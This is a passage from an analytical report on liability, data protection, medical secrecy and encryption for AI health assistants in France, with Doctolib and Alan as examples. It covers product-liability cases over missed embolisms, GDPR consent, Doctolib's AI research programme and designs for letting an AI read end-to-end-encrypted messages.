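Her reading also makes better sense of the new directive. Almost all software that helps people make decisions produces information. If that information could never show a defect, the rules would not cover a program that calculated a fatal dose of insulin when a person read the figure and injected the drug, but would cover it when a pump did so automatically. Lawmakers deliberately included AI systems, so they are unlikely to have wanted that result. The exclusion of e-books still makes sense on her reading, because it means that a novel is not a product even though the device that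 displays it is.

The patient has the better argument if the AI worked out its answer from her own symptoms. The operator's position is stronger if its assistant only passed on someone else's text. If Doctolib's assistant accurately quoted a wrong dose from an article by one of the company's partner paediatricians, the mistake would be the human author's, as in *Krone*. If the assistant misread a correct article, or applied advice for adults to a baby, the software would have caused the error. An investigator would need the logs to tell these cases apart.

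*Product Liability for Information products?*, in the *European Review of Private Law*, accepts the result in *Krone* but not all of the Court's arguments. The case also concerned a printed newspaper under the 1985 directive, so neither side can treat the ruling as decisive for an AI. A French court could refer the question to the Court of Justice, which usually takes more than a year to answer. A patient who cannot wait should also claim for fault.

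### The embolism case without proof of fault

If an assistant launched in January 2027 gives the woman the wrong answer, and French courts can apply the directive's rules, the conversation should be enough to make her claim plausible. She could then ask for the operator's test results on suspected clots, the record of which model answered and any similar complaints.

The operator's main defence would be that the assistant is safe overall, even though this answer was wrong. An assistant that correctly refers 98% of suspected clots may do better than some doctors. The court would then have to decide whether a single mistake proves a defect. If it does, operators would be liable for every mistake that harms a patient, which is a stricter rule than doctors face. But if only average performance counted, patients in the remaining 2% could never win, and liability without fault would add little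 to liability for fault.

The directive does not settle this, and courts will probably look at the type of mistake. Users of a health assistant can reasonably expect it to recognise a well-known warning sign such as calf pain with breathlessness, so a court could treat advice to rest as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The operator would have a fair chance of defending itself if the only symptom had been vague tiredness that many doctors would also have missed.

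*Boston Scientific Medizintechnik*, a 2015 judgment on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, gives the patient some support. The Court of Justice held that if devices in one series may have a defect, each of them can count as defective, without proof that the particular patient's device has failed. Every user of an assistant shares the same software, so a known weakness with clots would be relevant to all of them. The judgment may help less here, though, because the Court stressed how dangerous a failure would be for patients who depend on such implants, and a person using an assistant can still phone a doctor.

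To establish causation, the patient would argue that lasting injury is the kind of harm typically caused by an assistant's failure to recognise an embolism. If the court presumed the link, she could ask for the full €400,000. The operator could partly rebut the presumption with an expert's opinion that treatment that night was not certain to have saved her. The court would then probably award €160,000, the same 40% for her lost chance as in a claim for fault. Product liability therefore makes the claim easier to win but does not necessarily increase the award.

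Product liability matters most when no doctor saw the AI's answer, because a patient who can't prove that the operator was careless might otherwise receive nothing. If a doctor approved the answer, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the operator owes the patient. She can claim the whole sum from the operator, which can then seek a contribution from the doctor.

The doctor gains less, because when two parties are liable to the same victim, French courts generally make the one at fault bear the final cost, ahead of one who is liable without fault. An operator that had paid the €160,000 could therefore try to recover all of it from an independent reviewing doctor, unless the doctor's insurer proved that the operator was also at fault.

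### The operator and its model supplier

As the manufacturer, Alan or Doctolib is liable for the whole assistant, so the patient does not need to know which language model generated the answer. The terms of use cannot take away her rights, because neither the Code nor the directive allows a manufacturer to exclude this liability to an injured person.

The patient can also sue the model supplier if its model was defective and made the assistant defective. The directive counts intangible items and some digital services as components, so it should cover a model that the operator reaches over the internet. If the supplier is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the company that imported the component. Alan uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so a court might have to decide whether Microsoft is the importer.

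Proving that a general model is defective will be difficult. OpenAI could argue that people expect less medical reliability from a model made for every subject than from an insurer's health assistant. Under both the Code and the directive, it would also have a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. Alan decides what Mo asks, which sources it uses and which replies its filter clears. If Alan had instructed the model to keep patients calm and avoid unnecessary referrals, Alan would be largely responsible for the advice to "rest".

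The supplier's position is weaker if it advertises the model for health questions, or if it changes the model without notice and the new version misses warning signs that the old one caught. An operator that saved its test results from before and after the change would have good evidence against the supplier. If the operator never tested the model on clots, it would have trouble showing which company's work had failed.

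If both are liable, the patient can again claim the full amount from either. When neither company was at fault, French courts generally split the cost equally, so each would bear €80,000 of the €160,000. Their contract may change this split, because the ban on excluding liability protects injured people and businesses have more freedom to divide the cost between themselves. Large suppliers commonly limit what they owe business customers, sometimes to a sum linked to recent fees. An operator that accepted such a cap could have to pay the patient the full amount and recover very little of it from the supplier.

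The directive lets an operator waive all recourse against the maker of a software component if that maker is a micro or small enterprise. Such a waiver would protect a start-up that sells a symptom-checking module to a large insurer. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are too big to qualify, but they may obtain much the same result through their bargaining power.

### Doctors and clinics that only use the product

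A doctor who uses another company's assistant is not its manufacturer. The leading case, *Dutrueux* (C-495/10), concerned a 13-year-old boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during an operation at Besançon's university hospital. In 2011 the Court of Justice held that the directive did not govern the liability of a hospital that merely used the mattress. France could make the hospital liable without fault, provided that the patient or the hospital could still pursue the producer.

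Under French law, public hospitals are liable to patients for defective equipment used in their care even when the hospital is not at fault, whereas private clinics and independent doctors are normally liable only for their own fault. If the same faulty AI assistant sent one patient home from a public hospital and another from a private clinic, the hospital patient could claim from the hospital, but the clinic patient might have to sue the manufacturer.

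A private clinic loses this protection and takes on the manufacturer's liability if it puts its own name on a licensed chatbot or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control. Retraining a chatbot on the clinic's own records could count as a substantial modification if it made the product riskier. To remain a user, a clinic should keep the supplier's brand visible and leave changes to the supplier.

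### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Product liability does not help a patient whose only claim is that a doctor or clinic used an AI carelessly. The European Commission had planned separate rules for such claims in the AI Liability Directive, one of its proposals of 28 September 2022 on liability for products and AI (Wery, 2022, *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l’IA*). Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, date the proposal's formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025, eight months after the Commission announced its plan to withdraw it.

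Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, even before the victim sued. If she had proved a relevant fault, such as a clinic's failure to follow the instructions, the court could have presumed that this fault caused the AI's wrong output. She would still have had to prove that the output caused her injury. The proposal would also have covered some losses that product liability excludes, such as harm from discrimination.

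French claimants can already obtain evidence before a trial, so they lost mainly the presumption that a user's carelessness caused the AI's wrong answer. If a private clinic ignored a supplier's warning not to use its chatbot for chest pain, an injured patient must still prove that following the warning would have prevented the bad advice.

The proposal would not have helped the woman with the embolism sue the doctor who approved "rest". Its preamble excluded cases where an AI only advises a person who then makes the harmful decision, on the ground that a court can trace the harm to that person in the usual way. She could have used the presumption against the operator only if she first proved a fault, and she can still sue the operator for fault. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) cites four decisions of the Cour de cassation from 15 November 2023, which confirm that a victim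 can sue a producer for fault, for example for keeping a product in circulation despite knowing of its defect. An operator that received repeated complaints about missed clots and left its assistant unchanged could therefore be liable even if the courts decided, following *Krone*, that the assistant's answers were only information.

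## Health data: consent, medical secrecy, hosting and reuse

If a patient's messages leak, or if an operator uses them to train AI without telling her, she has to rely on data-protection law and medical secrecy, because product liability does not cover invasions of privacy. How those rules apply depends partly on whether the assistant provides care. An operator that only gives information will normally need her explicit consent to use her messages. One that provides care may not need it, but the people who handle her messages must then keep medical secrecy or risk criminal penalties.

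### One message and who handles it

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines health data as personal data that relate to someone's physical or mental health and reveal something about it. If a woman tells Doctolib's assistant that her calf has hurt since a flight, her message is health data. Article 9 prohibits the use of such data unless one of its exceptions applies.

Less obvious messages can also be health data. *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided by the Court of Justice on 4 October 2024, concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. The Court held that customers' orders were health data even if the medicines needed no prescription, because the orders could reveal something about the buyer's health. It was enough that the medicine was probably for the buyer. By the same reasoning, a question about which vascular clinics open on Saturdays would probably be health data once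 Doctolib could link it to an account. A rival pharmacist had brought the case, and the Court accepted that national law may let competitors sue over GDPR breaches. Alan and Doctolib could therefore face GDPR action from competitors as well as from patients and the CNIL.

Doctolib's privacy policy for patients, the *Politique de protection des Données à caractère personnel* (July 2026), already covers the assistant. It lists Microsoft, Google and Anthropic as suppliers of the assistant's AI models. The table shows how the message about the calf passes through the companies on Doctolib's list.

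| Who | What they do with the message | Role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Doctolib | Decides why and how the assistant uses the message, and how long to keep it. | Controller |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Stores it. | Processor |
| Microsoft, Google or Anthropic | Provides the model that writes the reply. | Processor |
| The doctor she then books | Receives the reason for the appointment and keeps a medical record. | Separate controller, for whom Doctolib runs the diary as a processor |

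Doctolib states that its processors may use patients' data only for the tasks it lists. A model supplier that used a patient's message to improve its own products would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis.

If the woman instead writes to her doctor through Doctolib's patient messaging, the doctor is the controller and Doctolib only carries the message. Doctolib's data contract with care providers, the *Accord sur la protection des données à caractère personnel*, requires it to refer patients who ask about such data to the provider. To delete everything she has written about her leg, she may therefore have to make separate requests to Doctolib and her doctor, even though she typed it all in the same app.

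### Consent or care

Under the GDPR, a controller needs a legal basis under Article 6 to process any personal data and, for health data, also an exception under Article 9. For its assistant, Doctolib relies on its contract with the user under Article 6 and on the user's consent under Article 9.

Consent must be explicit, free, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A patient worried about her leg may not read a privacy notice carefully, but she can refuse the assistant and still book a doctor, so her choice is reasonably free. Her consent is informed only if she knows that American companies supply the models. It allows Doctolib to use her data, but it does not make an unlawful medical act lawful or waive her right to compensation for a wrong answer.

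The alternative to consent is the exception for care in Article 9(2)(h). Doctors rely on it every day, which is why they don't ask for consent before writing notes about a patient. It covers data necessary for diagnosis or treatment, provided that a professional bound by secrecy uses them or is responsible for their use.

Alan could have made a good case for this exception in 2024, when a doctor read every conversation with Mo. That case would be harder to make today for replies that the filter clears, because Alan would have to identify a professional responsible for an exchange that none has read. An operator that claimed this exception would also be admitting that it provides diagnosis or care, and would risk prosecution for illegal practice. An operator that says it only provides information is safer relying on consent.

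### Medical secrecy and the care team

Article L1110-4 of the Public Health Code gives a right to secrecy to anyone in the care of a health professional, or of an establishment or service that the code regulates. The duty of secrecy extends to staff and to anyone else whose work brings them into contact with the establishment. Under Article 226-13 of the Criminal Code, a person who learns a secret through their profession or duties and reveals it risks a year in prison and a €15,000 fine.

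Doctors, nurses and other professionals in the same care team can share what they need to know about a patient unless she objects. Article L1110-12 defines the team as professionals who take part directly in the care of the same patient. They must also work in the same establishment, belong to a recognised joint organisation, or be accepted by the patient as members of her team. Professionals who are not in the same team need her prior consent to share information.

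An AI company cannot join the care team because it is not a professional. It can still handle patients' data as a technical contractor, but French authorities have been strict about contractors who read medical files. In 2013 the CNIL gave the hospital in Saint-Malo formal notice for letting an outside company read hundreds of patients' records to code them for billing. The government changed the rules in 2018 to allow such contractors under the control of a hospital doctor. A clinic that sends consultations to a language model has a similar problem, so it needs a contract that limits the supplier to the clinic's instructions, and it should send only the data the task requires.

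Doctolib accepts in its contract with care providers that the data they enter are subject to professional secrecy under Article 226-13. The code also imposes secrecy on companies that host health data for others and on their staff who can access it.

A patient who writes directly to an AI may have less protection. If Alan's chat is a care service, medical secrecy should cover everything she types there, including messages that only Mo processes. If Doctolib's assistant only provides information, she has told her symptoms to a technology company, and the GDPR protects her but medical secrecy might not. Doctolib says its employees have a contractual duty of confidentiality, which is weaker than a criminal one. The companies say they do not practise medicine, but they don't mention that this position could leave patients with less protection.

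Medical secrecy has exceptions. Article 226-14 of the Criminal Code, for example, allows professionals to report child abuse. Similarly, Doctolib's policy says the company may pass necessary information to emergency services or health professionals if a conversation with the assistant reveals a serious danger to the user or her child. This could save a life, but parents should know about it before they describe a child's injuries to the assistant.

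### Impact assessment

Before using health data on a large scale, a controller must carry out an impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. The assessment must describe what will happen to the data, explain why this is necessary, and set out the risks to people and the measures that reduce them. This duty applies to Doctolib because it has millions of potential users. If the risk remains high despite these measures, Doctolib must consult the CNIL before launch.

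The data protection impact assessment should cover exposure to family, colleagues and staff as well as hacking. A husband might open the app on a shared tablet and read his wife's questions about a pregnancy, or a Doctolib employee might look up a neighbour. The assistant could also bring up an old message about depression while a user is showing the screen to a colleague. Doctolib could reduce these risks by asking for a password before opening the chat, recording staff access and letting users delete individual conversations. The GDPR does not require companies to publish these assessments, so patients usually have to trust that the operator carried them out properly.

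### Certified hosting and American suppliers

Article L1111-8 of the Public Health Code requires hosts to have HDS certification only if the health data come from prevention, diagnosis, care or social support. An operator that says it only provides information could argue that its conversations fall outside this rule, but neither Alan nor Doctolib has risked relying on that argument. Doctolib stores all its users' personal data, not just health data, with a certified host, AWS, and has held its own HDS certificate since October 2021.

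In a 2022 answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said it was updating the standard for hosting health data. Since May 2026, all certified hosts have had to meet the new version, which requires them to store health data in the European Economic Area and tell customers if anyone could access it from outside that area.

AWS meets the storage rule, but its parent company is American, and Doctolib acknowledges that US authorities could legally compel AWS to give them access in specific cases. AWS does not have SecNumCloud, the French state's stricter security label, which includes protection against foreign laws. The Connexion's *Doctolib set to use some patient data for AI research* reports that Doctolib has so far resisted calls to move from AWS to a European provider. However, Doctolib's July policy lists a second host for its services, S3NS, a Thales company that runs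 Google's cloud technology in France.

During the Covid vaccination campaign, associations and doctors' unions, including the UFML, asked the Conseil d'État to suspend the state's partnership with Doctolib because an American company, AWS, hosted the data. The judge refused in March 2021. The data covered people's identities and appointments but not their medical reasons for being eligible, Doctolib deleted them within three months, and a third party in France held the encryption key. Doctolib can rely on that decision only to a limited extent for its assistant, which will collect detailed symptoms, keep them for years and send them to a model that has to process them in readable form.

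In June 2026 the satirical weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* started a controversy over whether Doctolib shares medical data with American AI companies. Clubic's *Vos données médicales chez Doctolib transmises aux géants américains ?* (2026) found a more nuanced picture in the official documents. Doctolib's July policy answers much of the question for the assistant. Under this policy, American companies supply the models and may have access to the messages they need, but on servers in the EU and only as Doctolib's processors.

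If data go to the United States, the GDPR requires a legal basis for the transfer. The usual one is the Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in July 2023 for American companies that sign up to it. Philippe Latombe, a French deputy, challenged the framework, and he appealed after the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, so an operator would be unwise to rely on this one alone.

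### Keeping, copying and correcting the conversation

Doctolib keeps messages to the assistant for two years to provide the service, and for three years if it uses them for research or to improve its products. Shorter periods would protect privacy better but could deprive an injured patient of evidence. Patients generally have ten years to sue over a physical injury, from the date their condition stabilises. If a wrong answer leads to an embolism and a long recovery, the conversation may have been deleted before the patient sees a lawyer. Doctolib can keep data longer for legal disputes, but it is safer for patients to save their own copy.

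Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a patient can ask for a copy of her data and should normally receive it within a month. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22), a 2023 case about a German dentist, the Court of Justice held that a patient is entitled to a free first copy of her medical records, even if she wants it in order to sue. The woman with the embolism could request her records this way before paying a lawyer to ask a judge for them.

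She can also have errors corrected. The Health Data Hub (2026), the public body that gives researchers access to French health data, advises patients to ask the professional or institution that treated them. If the assistant has recorded the wrong leg, the operator should fix it. The AI's conclusion is harder to correct. Even if "Probably a muscle strain" was medically wrong, it is an accurate record of what the AI told her, and deleting it would destroy evidence. The operator should keep the sentence and add a note that it was mistaken, so that the assistant doesn't rely on it later.

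### Children and relatives

In France, people can consent to online services' use of their data from the age of 15. For younger children, the child and a parent must consent together. Doctolib users must be over 15 to have their own account, but parents can book for younger children. Doctolib requires the parent to guarantee that the child has received information suited to their maturity and had a chance to consent. A parent can plausibly do this for a 13-year-old, but not for a baby, who can't understand the information or consent.

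French law lets minors keep some care secret from their parents. But if a girl of 14 can ask an assistant about contraception only through her mother's account, her mother may read the conversation. Mo is open only to adults, which avoids this problem, though parents can still ask it about their children.

Consent is harder to rely on when a user writes about an adult relative. If a man writes that his 82-year-old mother keeps forgetting her heart tablets, he discloses her health data, and he cannot consent for her unless he is her legal representative. The GDPR doesn't apply to his private use of the app, but it does apply to Doctolib. The exception for care would suit this message better than consent if a professional were responsible for the service. Otherwise, the operator should encourage him to describe the problem without identifying her, and should not add what he writes to a lasting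 profile of her.

### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's ability to repay, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. Operators of AI assistants can argue much the same, that their assistants only advise and patients make the decisions.

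Bad advice to rest probably falls outside Article 22, even if the patient relies on it heavily, because she is deciding about herself. The lender also relied heavily on what it was given, but it was deciding about someone else.

The article is more likely to apply when the software determines what other people do for a patient. Mo's filter may be an example, because when it marks a reply "no review needed", with no human involved, a professional will almost certainly not check that reply. Alan could answer that it has refused the patient nothing, since she can ask to talk to a professional. That answer would be weaker if she asked for a doctor and an AI rating of her symptoms put her at the back of the queue.

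If Article 22 applies, an operator that uses health data needs the patient's explicit consent or a specific law in the public interest. It must also let the patient reach a person and contest the decision. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22), the Court of Justice ruled that companies must explain clearly how they used someone's data to reach an automated result, and that a list of model names or a mathematical formula would not be enough.

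### Training AI is a separate purpose

A patient's consent to receive an answer to a medical question does not cover the use of her message to train future models. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, an operator needs to justify that reuse separately. Doctolib can delete a stored conversation, but removing one patient's influence from a trained model is much harder, so a choice made before training protects her better than one made afterwards.

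In *En savoir plus sur la recherche et le développement de produits innovants* (2024), Doctolib told patients that it would process their health data for research and product development only if they agreed through their account. Its July 2026 policy still requires explicit consent to use health data for research, product improvement and AI training, but now makes an exception for research and studies in the public interest. The data listed for these purposes include messages to the assistant, so the policy would allow Doctolib to use some conversations for such research without asking patients, though it has not announced any plan to do so.

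### Doctolib's research programme

Doctolib had already used the public-interest exception for other health data. On 8 July 2026 it emailed users that a new research programme would include their data unless they objected. Loupia points out that the opt-out link was at the very bottom of the message. According to 24matins' *Doctolib va mobiliser des données de santé pour son IA clinique* (2026), the programme is due to last three years and began in August with a doctoral project. Two Doctolib researchers are working on it with two from HeKA, a joint team of the computer science institute Inria, the medical research institute Inserm and Université Paris Cité.

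The researchers want to help professionals make better use of patients' medical histories. Their tools could predict how a disease will develop, suggest the right specialist or identify people at higher risk of diabetes in one, five or ten years. The Connexion describes a second project on measuring the confidence of generative models used in medicine. That work could make patient assistants safer too, because if a model's uncertainty could be measured, more of the doubtful cases could be sent to a doctor.

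The programme can use diagnoses, prescriptions, blood tests, images and notes that patients or professionals have entered. It covers adult users and adult relatives linked to their accounts, but not children. Doctolib replaces names with codes and will keep the data for at most five years. Users could object through an online form, with a separate form for each relative. 24matins reports that users who wanted to stay out of the training data had to object before technical training started in September.

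The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, called on patients to refuse. It objects that silence counts as agreement even if a patient never received the email or didn't understand it. It also warns that a rare disease, a birth date and a series of appointments may be enough to identify someone from pseudonymised data. LDH would have preferred the health ministry or a public body such as the social security system to run the research. The consumer association Que Choisir also objected to inclusion by default, and Juliette Alibert questioned on France Culture whether patients could make an informed choice in the middle of summer.

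Doctolib replies that it complies with the CNIL's rules, that the data are encrypted, and that only the researchers can see them in a closed environment in Europe. It also says it will not use the data commercially or to train its internal models. These commitments answer some of the criticism, but patients cannot check them. Research and commercial use could also become harder to separate later, because Doctolib may want to build products on what the researchers discover.

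24matins and The Connexion report that the programme's research counts as being in the public interest, while LDH quotes Doctolib as claiming a "legitimate interest" in research. These can both be true. Legitimate interest is a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR that a private company can use. The research exception in Article 9 then allows the use of health data without consent, and French law adds that such research must serve a public interest. Whether a programme led by a company with products to sell meets that condition is debatable, but the involvement of public research institutes helps Doctolib's case.

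Doctolib says it follows MR-004, a standard set of CNIL rules for research that reuses existing health data. A company that meets those rules declares its compliance and does not need the CNIL's permission for each project. LDH noted in July that nobody knew whether the CNIL had been consulted, and the CNIL does not appear to have taken a public position on the programme since. Under MR-004, the CNIL can check projects after they begin, so its silence does not imply approval or criticism.

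Care providers are the controllers of the data they enter in Doctolib. In the February 2026 version of its contract with them, Doctolib promised to reuse patients' health data for research only with the provider's specific authorisation, and only after obtaining patients' consent or the necessary administrative authorisations. It also said it would include only patients who had accepted through their account. These terms are hard to reconcile with including 50 million people by default five months later. Doctolib may have changed the contract since, or may argue that MR-004 takes the place of an authorisation. A doctor who never agreed to the reuse should ask which version applies.

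### The two consents requested since late November

For the assistant itself, Doctolib has chosen to ask users for consent first. *Doctolib : ce mail de consentement est authentique* (Leduc, 2026) explains the two choices users now face.

| | Health history | Health support |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Past appointments, prescriptions and reports kept in the app | Personal reminders about vaccines and screening, and the future AI assistant |
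| If the user refuses | She has 30 days to download her documents before Doctolib deletes them. | She does not get these services. |
| Effect on booking | None | None |

If a user does not answer, Doctolib blocks access to her history until she decides, but deletes nothing. She can change her choices later in the settings, and refusing does not affect the records her doctors keep. She can also keep her history in the app without accepting the AI.

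Separating the two choices follows the rule that consent must be specific, but the second choice still combines vaccine reminders with an AI assistant that discusses symptoms. A user might reasonably want the reminders without the assistant, and European data-protection authorities generally expect separate consent for separate purposes. Doctolib could solve this by asking for consent again when someone first opens the assistant. It may do so, since its July policy lists consent for the assistant separately from consent for personalised recommendations.

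The 30-day limit also puts some pressure on users. Someone who has kept years of prescriptions in the app may accept because she has no time to download them. This probably does not make her consent invalid, because Doctolib has no reason to keep a history she does not want kept. Sending a reminder before deleting anything would be fairer.

### What the CNIL has punished

In May 2023 the CNIL fined the health website Doctissimo €380,000, of which €280,000 was for breaches of the GDPR and the rest for its use of cookies. Doctissimo had collected answers to online health quizzes without valid consent, kept data too long and stored passwords insecurely. An AI assistant that asks about symptoms collects much the same information, but in more detail and from identified users.

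In September 2024 the CNIL fined Cegedim Santé, which sells software to doctors, €800,000. The company had passed on data from doctors' practices for studies and statistics. It treated the data as anonymous, but each patient had a code that linked successive consultations, and the CNIL found that the data could be used to identify patients. Cegedim Santé therefore had to get the CNIL's authorisation or comply with one of its standards, and it had done neither.

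This is the closest precedent for Doctolib's research programme. An important difference is that Doctolib acknowledges its data are only pseudonymised and says it follows the CNIL's standard. If the CNIL investigated, it would therefore look mainly at whether Doctolib complied with it, for example by informing relatives who have no account and limiting the data to what each project needs.

Neither fine would hurt a company as large as Doctolib much, but for the most serious violations the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Patients can also claim compensation under Article 82 if a violation harms them, including for distress. Leaks are a danger in this sector. LDH cites the theft of data on 33 million people from Viamedis and Almerys, which process payments for health insurers, and 24matins mentions attacks on Almerys in May 2026 and on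 Cegedim Santé the previous winter.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) will change how patients access their records and how health data is used for research. It entered into force on 26 March 2025 and applies in stages. From March 2029, patients should be able to share a summary of their medical history and their prescriptions electronically with professionals across the EU. A doctor in Lisbon could then see that a French patient with a painful calf takes the contraceptive pill, which increases the risk of a clot. Test results, medical images and hospital discharge reports follow in March 2031.

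Most of the rules on reuse also apply from March 2029. Researchers and companies will apply for a permit from a public health data access body and work on the data in a secure environment. The regulation expressly allows them to use the data to train AI for health purposes, but prohibits using it to raise someone's insurance premium or to target advertising. Patients will not have to consent, but they can opt out without giving a reason and change their minds later.

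Doctolib's research programme already resembles this system, because it includes people by default and lets them refuse. The main difference is that, under the new rules, an independent body will have to approve an application before a company obtains other organisations' data, whereas Doctolib selected its own project and already had the data. Alan and Doctolib may also have to give other researchers, including competitors, access to some of their data. It is less clear whether this would include chat messages, because the regulation covers listed categories, such as electronic health records and data from wellness apps.

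### The proposed changes to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, in a separate part of the digital package that led to the AI Act changes of July 2026. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the amendments, so the current GDPR will apply when Doctolib launches its assistant.

Under the Commission's proposal, companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, with safeguards and a right for people to object. A new exception in Article 9 of the GDPR would allow sensitive data that remain in a training set despite a company's efforts to avoid and remove them, so it would do little for an operator that deliberately trains on health conversations. The proposal would also treat pseudonymised data as personal only for organisations that can realistically identify the people concerned. If lawmakers accept this, a research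 team that receives coded records from Doctolib might fall outside the GDPR, while Doctolib would still be covered because it can link the codes to names.

Another change would let operators refuse a request for data, or charge for it, if the person making it abused the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An operator might try to use this against a harmed patient who wants a copy of her conversation in order to sue, although the Court of Justice protected that use in *FT v DW*. Lawmakers could prevent the dispute by stating that patients may always obtain their own health records free of charge, whatever they plan to do with them.

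## End-to-end encryption when an AI has to read the message

The rules on consent and secrecy restrict what an operator may do with a patient's messages. Encryption can also make some misuse technically impossible. End-to-end encryption, the strongest form, gives the keys only to the patient and her doctor, so the operator cannot read their messages. This works well when a doctor answers, but an AI on a server needs readable text. An operator that adds one has to weaken the encryption, move the AI off the server, or find a way to keep the text from its own staff.

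### How a message gets from patient to doctor

Suppose the woman with the painful calf writes to her doctor in an app with end-to-end encryption.

1. Her phone and the doctor's device each create two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock something, but only the private key, which stays on the device, can unlock it.
2. Her app fetches the doctor's public key from the operator's server.
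3. The app creates a random key for this one message and encrypts the text with it. It then locks one copy of the message key for the doctor and another for her, so that she can reread what she wrote.
4. The server stores the encrypted text and the two locked copies. The operator can see who wrote to whom and when, but the text looks like random characters.
5. The doctor's device unlocks the message key with its private key and decrypts the text.

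The patient still has to trust the operator to some extent. The operator could read the message if it gave her app a false public key in step 2, so well-designed apps let users check each other's keys. The operator also writes the app and could in principle release an update that copies the text before encrypting it.

Most online services use two weaker kinds of encryption instead, usually together.

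| Kind | Whom it keeps out | Who can still read the message |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | Someone who intercepts the message between the phone and the server | The operator, as soon as it arrives |
| At rest | A thief who takes a disk or a copy of the database without the keys | The operator, whose software decrypts the data whenever it needs them |
| End-to-end | The operator, its host and anyone who breaks into their servers | The patient, the doctor and anyone who gets into their devices |

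An operator can therefore truthfully say that it encrypts all its data even though its staff can read every message. For the same reason, an AI can work with the first two kinds of encryption but not, without some further arrangement, with the third. A language model calculates its reply from the words in the question, so it cannot answer when encryption has turned words such as "calf" and "flight" into text that looks random.

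### Five ways to let an AI answer

The simplest approach is for the patient's phone to decrypt the conversation and send the AI only the part she wants to ask about. Her exchange with the doctor stays end-to-end encrypted, but the operator can read whatever she sends to the AI, so her privacy depends on how long anyone keeps it. Alan does something similar with a journaling tool. According to Alan's *Privacy Policy* (2026), dated 26 November, an AI on Microsoft's Azure cloud processes what members write, but Alan stores the exchanges only on the member's device.

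An operator could instead give the AI service its own pair of keys. The patient's app would then encrypt a third copy of the message key for the AI. The company that hosts the database still could not read the messages, and the AI could consult earlier ones even when the patient's phone was off. But the operator runs the AI service, so it could read everything the AI can. This would be end-to-end encryption only if the AI counts as one of the ends, which few patients would expect. The AI's private key would also be an attractive target for thieves because it could be used to decrypt a great many conversations.

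If the model runs on the patient's phone, the question never has to leave it. Apple's *Health Privacy White Paper* (2023) describes a similar approach, in which the company's software generates health data on the device where it can. Apple also end-to-end encrypts the data in its Health app for people who use two-factor authentication. But a model small enough for a phone is generally less capable than one on a server, and older phones may not run it at all. The operator also would not learn that the model was missing blood clots unless patients reported it, and patients would have to install an update to get the correction.

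The fourth way is to run the model on a server that the operator cannot look inside. Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. WhatsApp announced a similar system, Private Processing, in April 2025 for features such as summarising unread messages. In both designs, the phone requests proof of which software the server is running and compares it with a public record that outside researchers can inspect. The phone then encrypts the request so that only a server running that software can open it. The server deletes the text after replying.

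With sealed hardware, patients rely less on the operator's promises and more on the companies that design the chips and the researchers who check the software. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines used inexpensive equipment to extract secrets from several widely used sealed-hardware chips. Sealed hardware therefore protects better against a curious employee than against someone who controls the data centre. Alan and Doctolib would also need their model suppliers to offer models on sealed hardware, or would have to download a model and run it themselves.

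The last way is to calculate with encrypted data without ever decrypting them, which cryptographers call homomorphic encryption. In some systems, a server can combine two encrypted numbers and obtain the encrypted form of their sum:

Enc(3) ⊕ Enc(4) = Enc(7)

The server cannot read any of the three numbers, and only the patient can decrypt the 7. Fully homomorphic encryption also allows multiplication, which is enough for any calculation. An operator could use it to calculate a score that adds a point for each risk factor for a blood clot, such as recent surgery or a swollen calf. In theory, this method protects patients best, but it is too slow for a live conversation with a large language model. Such a model performs billions of operations for every word, and the encryption makes each of them far slower.

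The table follows the message "My left calf has hurt since a long flight" through the second and fourth of these arrangements.

| Stage | The AI service holds a key | The model runs in sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| On her phone | The app encrypts the message and locks copies of the key for her, the doctor and the AI. | The app checks the server's software, then encrypts the message for that server. |
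| On the operator's ordinary servers | The database stores text that the host cannot read. | The network passes on text that the operator cannot read. |
| At the AI | The AI service decrypts the text and gives it to the model. If another company runs the model, that company receives the text too. | The server decrypts the text in protected memory and runs the model there. |
| The reply | The AI service encrypts "See a doctor today" for her and the doctor. | The server encrypts the reply for her phone and deletes both texts. |
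| Afterwards | The doctor can open the conversation. So can an engineer who has access to the AI service. | Only she has a copy, unless she shares it or the operator has programmed the server to send it to a doctor. |

### What Doctolib promised and what it says now

Doctolib began working with Tanker, a French encryption company, in 2019. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Doctolib ne chiffre pas de bout en bout l'intégralité de ses données* (2022), Doctolib said in June 2020 that end-to-end encryption made health data accessible only to patients and their health professionals, "in all circumstances". In July 2020, intruders accessed information about 6,128 appointments.

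Doctolib (2022) announced in January that it had bought Tanker. It said that end-to-end encryption "will continue to be implemented to all Doctolib solutions", and that its new teams were investing in sealed hardware and homomorphic encryption. Four months later, Radio France's investigative unit, with help from the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net, examined the data sent between a patient's computer and Doctolib. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, they found that Doctolib could read appointment details, including the patient's name, the doctor's specialty and the reason for the visit. Medical reports, prescriptions and video consultations were end-to-end encrypted.

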